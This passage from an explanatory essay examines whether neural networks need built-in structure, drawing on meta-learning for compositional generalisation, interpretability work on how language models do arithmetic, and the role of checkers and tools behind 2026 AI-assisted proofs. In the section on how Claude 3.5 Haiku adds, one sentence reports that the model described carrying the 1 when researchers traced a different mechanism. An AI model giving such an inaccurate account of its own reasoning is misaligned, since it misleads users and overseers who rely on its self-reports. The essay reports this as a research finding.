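Pretraining on deleting repeats made sorting easier but reversed addition much harder, so biases learned from data can be as task-specific as the activation functions of Teney and colleagues. The last row is more encouraging, because Jiang and colleagues combined weights from two pretrained networks into a single starting point that helped with all three tasks. None of these tests used sums longer than those in training.

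Similar methods can reduce the amount of data language models need. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on formal languages, such as strings of matched brackets, before training them on English. Their model with one billion weights then needed 33% less data to reach the same loss. They expected this to work best with languages that have the nested structure of natural language and that transformers can extend to longer strings, a condition they defined using C-RASP. But *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes a language outside C-RASP that later transferred better. It also notes that the gains did not persist consistently across model sizes and human languages, and that the method had no advantage over using the same computation to train on ordinary text.

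However, loss may be the wrong measure of a bias. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), brief training on manipulating a memory improved small language models' answers to questions that require several facts in sequence. The paper concludes that this training affects how models generalise as well as how easily they learn text.

### Practising composition

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not explain why thought is systematic. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", but nothing in a network guarantees this. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, proposed that a standard network can acquire this systematicity through practice.

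Researchers trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small invented languages. Each language has four words for colours and three for operations, such as "repeat the colour before this word three times". The network reads 14 example phrases with their meanings, followed by a new phrase to interpret. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network must work out a new language from the examples in its input. Its best run answered every question correctly on a test where people were right 80.7% of the time.

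The method also worked on SCAN, the dataset of commands. An ordinary transformer that has seen "jump" only on its own gets 99.27% of the combinations with "jump" wrong. When Lake and Baroni kept changing which word meant which action during training, the error rate fell to 0.22%. The architecture was almost the same, so this is strong evidence that training can supply a bias towards recombining words. But the error rate was 100% when the test required longer sequences of actions than those in training.

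Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same trained network on 100 random phrases in the language of the original test. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours, which should not affect accuracy. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one phrase, accuracy was 62% when green was the colour that the examples had shown only on its own, and 16% when yellow was.

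Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the number in the rule "repeat three times". Meta-training had included only operations that produce two to eight colours. The network could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, with declining accuracy, but not once or nine times. Outside that range it couldn't copy an answer that was already in its input. When they retrained the network without any rules of length four, it no longer learned those rules reliably, although its training still included rules of lengths three and five.

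Lake and Baroni had acknowledged that the method fails on tasks unlike those in meta-training, so the failure at nine was to be expected. The failures at four and on new phrases in a familiar kind of language are stronger evidence against the method. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, but a person who can repeat a colour three times and five times can presumably repeat it four times. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also conclude that current meta-learning systems handle such tasks only in a very narrow setting, if at all.

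### Has the designer's knowledge only moved?

Learned starting weights can provide much of the benefit expected from a suitable architecture, as long as new tasks resemble the tasks used to learn them. They reduce the number of examples needed, narrow the differences between architectures and can make a transformer combine words that it would otherwise treat separately. They have not replaced architectures that apply the same step to an input of any length. Pretraining also doesn't add layers to a transformer, so it still needs loops or written intermediate steps for problems that require more depth.

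Designers have moved much of their knowledge from the architecture to the practice tasks. Lake and Baroni wrote the generator that produces their languages, and Bencomo and colleagues chose the families of concepts and moduli. Ebtekar and colleagues use a counting argument to show that some such choice is unavoidable, since practice on past tasks helps with a new one only if the learner already assumes that they are related.

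But these methods require very different amounts of knowledge about the task. Lake and Baroni trained their network on the same skill they tested, which comes close to what Fujisawa and Kanai warn against, solving the task in the system's place. Pretraining a network to delete repeated symbols requires no knowledge of sorting, yet the network sorts better afterwards. Teney and colleagues needed enough example sums, but they did not need to know which activation function suits addition.

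Practice tasks are often easier to write than an architecture is to design, because the designer can demonstrate a skill without knowing how a network should carry it out. But the network may also learn limits the designer never meant to teach. Lake and Baroni had to set a maximum length for their generator and chose eight, and the network learned that limit along with the rule. A designer who instead reuses one set of weights for every column of a sum doesn't have to choose a maximum number of columns.

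## What do large language models show about built-in structure?

Lake and Baroni's network was trained on tasks from a single generator, whereas a large language model is trained on a very wide range of text and code, and then usually on problems with checkable answers. By late 2026, models of this general kind had produced proofs that mathematicians had wanted for decades.

An OpenAI model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. It wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. A committee of five experts examined the result and reported on it on 25 November 2026. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can check whether the proof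 is valid, but people have to check that it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's formal statement of the theorem was at first slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

The other case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had discovered a proof "working with Claude", the company's language model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He had also written it in Lean. A day later, the Lean community expressed "full confidence" in the proof on its blog, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

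Outsiders know little about the architecture of these systems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, as a transformer. OpenAI has published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that its layers contain many small feedforward networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports that it has about 117 billion weights, with only 5.1 to 5.5 billion active at a time. This model therefore has built-in modules, though nobody assigned one to arithmetic. There seems to be no comparable public description of the models behind the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a batch of other new results in October 2026, credits "an internal frontier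 model". That model may well be a large transformer, but this is a guess.

### Two views on scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually did better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in ways of discovering structure rather than the structure they have already discovered.

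Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio drew a different conclusion in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). They accepted that more data can replace some biases when new inputs resemble the training data. But they argued that a learner needs further biases to handle new kinds of input, such as modules it can recombine and a preference for relations that involve only a few variables at a time. They hoped that a few such principles would explain intelligence better than a long list of heuristics.

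These views are closer than they seem. Goyal and Bengio did not propose building in an addition table, and Sutton counted networks with convolution, a very general kind of structure, among the successes. The researchers differ over whether designers must supply reusable, stepwise structure or a general learner will find it with enough data and computation. Arithmetic is a fair test because the rule is short and ordinary text contains many examples.

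### How a language model adds

The language model Llama 3 8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to answer "226 − 68 =" in one pass. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of the model that produce 158. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the two answers. The components with large effects make up the arithmetic *circuit*. When the researchers held everything else at its average activity, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the second half of the network.

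Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to an operand in a particular range, a result with a given remainder, or two equal operands. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many answers, and the model outputs 158 because that answer gets the largest total increase. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons in this way. They call the mechanism a *bag of heuristics*, as opposed to an algorithm or a memorised list of sums. Goyal and Bengio had hoped that intelligence would not need such a collection.

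Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining the results of separate paths. Lindsey and colleagues found these paths by approximating the model with a replacement made of more interpretable units, called features, and tracing how the features affect one another. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described carrying the 1, which is the textbook method but not the one they had traced. The researchers caution that their tools give satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

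This scheme works only if the rough estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. That is easy enough for two-digit sums, but for twenty-digit sums the estimate would need nearly every digit right, which is almost as hard as computing the whole sum.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that finds the last digit of a sum by placing numbers on several circles, like hours on a clock face, and adding on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, the circle with ten positions gives 4, the circle with five gives 4 and the circle with two gives 0. Because 14 and 4 have the same positions on all three circles, the model also needs some information about size. The model appears to use the same addition module for calculations involving months.

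### Carries as a matter of degree

Models that read numbers digit by digit have to handle carries between tokens. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights. The model writes the leading digit first, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet written. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the totals of the columns to the right of the current one, starting with the nearest. Wen and colleagues define the *carry potential* as

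$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

The correct carry into a column is its carry potential $\Phi$, rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The hundreds column therefore has a carry potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and receives a carry of 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with random error $\epsilon$ and then rounds down, so its carry is $\lfloor \Phi + \epsilon \rfloor$. A small error doesn't affect the digit when $\Phi$ is 1.51, but it can change the digit by one when $\Phi$ is 0.99 or 1.01. The model's mistakes did cluster where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. Simple classifiers could also read the correct digit from the model's internal state in cases where the model wrote the wrong one. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had forced their networks into discrete states to prevent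 this kind of drift, but ordinary language-model training does not impose this constraint.

Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on nearly 17,000 products without letting them write out steps. Wen and colleagues' account predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit products worse than a constant error rate would have. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such parity effect, although their accuracy may have been too low to reveal one.

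### One rule or many?

Whatever these partial rules are, the models use them across different problem formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of important neurons common to all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one, which corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, these neurons are in layers where the answer is already emerging, so some of the corrections may come from copying the answer itself.

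Lindsey and colleagues found clearer evidence of reuse. The feature that handles 6 + 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. Csordás and colleagues' small networks learned addition separately for each of two pairs of inputs, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition feature in very different contexts.

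The model therefore uses many rules rather than one, and it uses each rule in many places. Reusing a fact about last digits lets the model learn from fewer examples and apply the fact in new contexts, but it doesn't give the model a procedure for adding numbers of any length.

The transformer architecture does not guarantee this outcome. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) trained a small transformer only on five-digit addition and reconstructed the accurate procedure it learned from its weights. When the researchers copied these weights into a larger model and trained it mostly on subtraction, the larger model used the addition circuits for both operations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic codes for numbers in all the language models it examines, but it finds a geometry that cleanly separates the remainders only with certain choices of data, architecture, optimiser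 and *tokeniser*, the program that divides text into tokens. In models that learn addition from scratch, the tokeniser determines whether periodic codes arise at all.

### Exact work without tools

Frontier models' errors cluster where they should if these models also round noisy carries. *AI-rithmetic* tested models from 2025 on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. It attributes most of the errors to two causes. Either the model shifted one number by a few places, or it mishandled a *close carry*, carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These two causes account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

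About one column in five involves a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them. If a model gets each one wrong independently with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ right with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 86% for $p = 1\%$ and $n = 15$. This formula fits several of the models well, though not perfectly. Data format matters too, since GPT-5, whose tokeniser groups digits in threes, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

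Multiplication is harder than addition because the number of partial products grows with the square of the number of digits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, while the accuracy of smaller models fell sharply at four. All the models failed at fifteen digits, although they could still add large numbers.

Following rules for many steps is a more general test. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, generated 116 random Turing machines that halt after 8 to 128 steps. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, giving each model the machine's rule table, the current tape and seven instructions for carrying out one step. A run ended at the first mistake. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, and the random seed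 to zero and left the other settings at their defaults, so the results may understate what the models can do. Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 steps, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 steps.

By 60 steps, fewer than a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs were still correct. Accuracy on each step could be high even so, since a constant success rate of 97.7% per step would leave only a quarter of runs correct at that point.

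The models also did better when given the whole history of the run than when given only the rules and the current tape, although the correct procedure does not need the history. Lima and colleagues suspect that the earlier written reasoning somehow makes the next step more likely to be right. By contrast, Cai and colleagues' recursive programs generalised because each call had no access to what had come before.

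Pai and Xian tested how well a model remembers an exact state, separately from how well it does arithmetic. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code through 64 rounds of updates to four numbers. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy the right numbers into each call. A model with 99% accuracy per call would finish correctly only 14% of the time.

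| Test | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and colleagues | Gemma 4 E2B, no written steps | 2-digit × 2-digit products | 40% correct |
| Bolton and colleagues | Gemma 4 E2B, no written steps | 3-digit × 4-digit products | 0.8% correct |
| Bolton and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B, no written steps | 3-digit × 3-digit products | 26.5% correct |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | frontier models | products of 8-digit numbers | above 50% correct |
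| Lima and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, written steps | Turing machines, 60 steps or more | under 25% of runs still correct |
| Pai and Xian | gpt-oss-120b, exact tools | MD5, 196 calls | 21 of 34 completed runs correct |

The last row leaves out 71 runs that never produced a code, including some that were aborted during development. None of these tests includes the models that produced the proofs, so the results may understate what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do unaided.

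### Where the exactness comes from

A model that makes a mistake every fifty steps cannot write a long proof in one go. Written reasoning, training on checkable answers and software that does not make such mistakes together make long proofs possible.

Written reasoning gives a model more sequential steps, as it did for the small transformers that tracked permutations. Pai and Xian found that where the reasoning appears in the input also matters. When they removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, success on MD5 collapsed. The model also failed, usually within the first 24 calls, when they moved the same text from the channel reserved for reasoning to the visible message. The weights were the same in every case. Presumably the model had learned in training to use its earlier reasoning only when it was in the reasoning channel.

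Reinforcement learning can make the written steps more accurate. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 × 79 by long multiplication. Before reinforcement learning, the model found both partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them incorrectly to get 4,858. Afterwards it wrote the correct answer, 4,898. A single example can't show how large the effect is.

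Checking individual steps helps much more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analysed a procedure with $N$ steps in which a checker accepts or rejects each attempt. The model keeps the first accepted result and gives up after $R$ rejections. Suppose that the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most $\rho$, and that an accepted result is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. If the earlier steps are right, the chance of completing the whole chain correctly is then at least

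$$\big[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\big]^N.$$

In a hypothetical example, a chain has 100 steps, a checker rejects half of all attempts, and one in 5,000 of the results it accepts is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the whole chain is right at least 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Without the checker, a model that is right half the time would almost never get all 100 steps right.

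More attempts reduce $\rho^R$ but leave $\alpha$ unchanged, so a chain can be only as reliable as its checker. A vote among several copies of a model is a fairly good checker for simple operations. In a second version of the MD5 test, Pai and Xian replaced the software tools with other copies of gpt-oss-120b and took the majority answer of three. The models computed whole codes this way, with no exact arithmetic from outside the models. For formal proofs, Lean brings $\alpha$ close to zero, so the model can make many mistakes as long as it sometimes finds a step that passes.

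A code interpreter also provides exactness, because it carries out the steps itself. *AI-rithmetic* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer errors with code execution, because it usually wrote a short program to add the numbers. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or miscopied its result. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the source code of MicroPy, a small programming language, and asked it to predict 996 individual steps of running programs. Claude wrote its own simulator in Python. Its remaining errors came from differences between the simulator and MicroPy, so they were mistakes in describing the rules rather than in applying them.

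Interpreters and proof checkers are sets of finite, exact, reusable operations, which is what Fujisawa and Kanai wanted networks to find. But programmers wrote these operations, which run outside the network. For addition, the programmers have solved the task for the system, since Python can already add. Lean helps much less with a new theorem, because it contains the rules of inference and a library of known results, but the model still has to find the proof.

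### Everything changes at once

The proofs support Sutton on one point, since a network can evidently contribute to difficult new mathematics without a designer building in how mathematicians reason. Learning from rewards and searching for steps that pass a check are also the two general methods he recommended.

Larger models in *AI-rithmetic* generally did better than smaller ones, but all of them made many mistakes on long sums, and the paper concludes that scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Goyal and Bengio were right to doubt that more data of the same kind would produce exact rules. But the remedies that worked were mostly changes to what the model writes, what training rewards and which software the model can call, rather than the modular networks they had in mind.

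The role of architecture in these results is much harder to determine, because the systems of 2026 differ from those of 2022 in size, training text, tokeniser, reinforcement learning, computation per answer and tools, and possibly in architectural changes that their developers have not disclosed. A transformer with a proof checker may succeed because attention suits mathematics, or because almost any large trainable network would succeed with the same data and checker. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in architecture and test both with and without tools. They do this routinely with small networks, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the systems behind the proofs.
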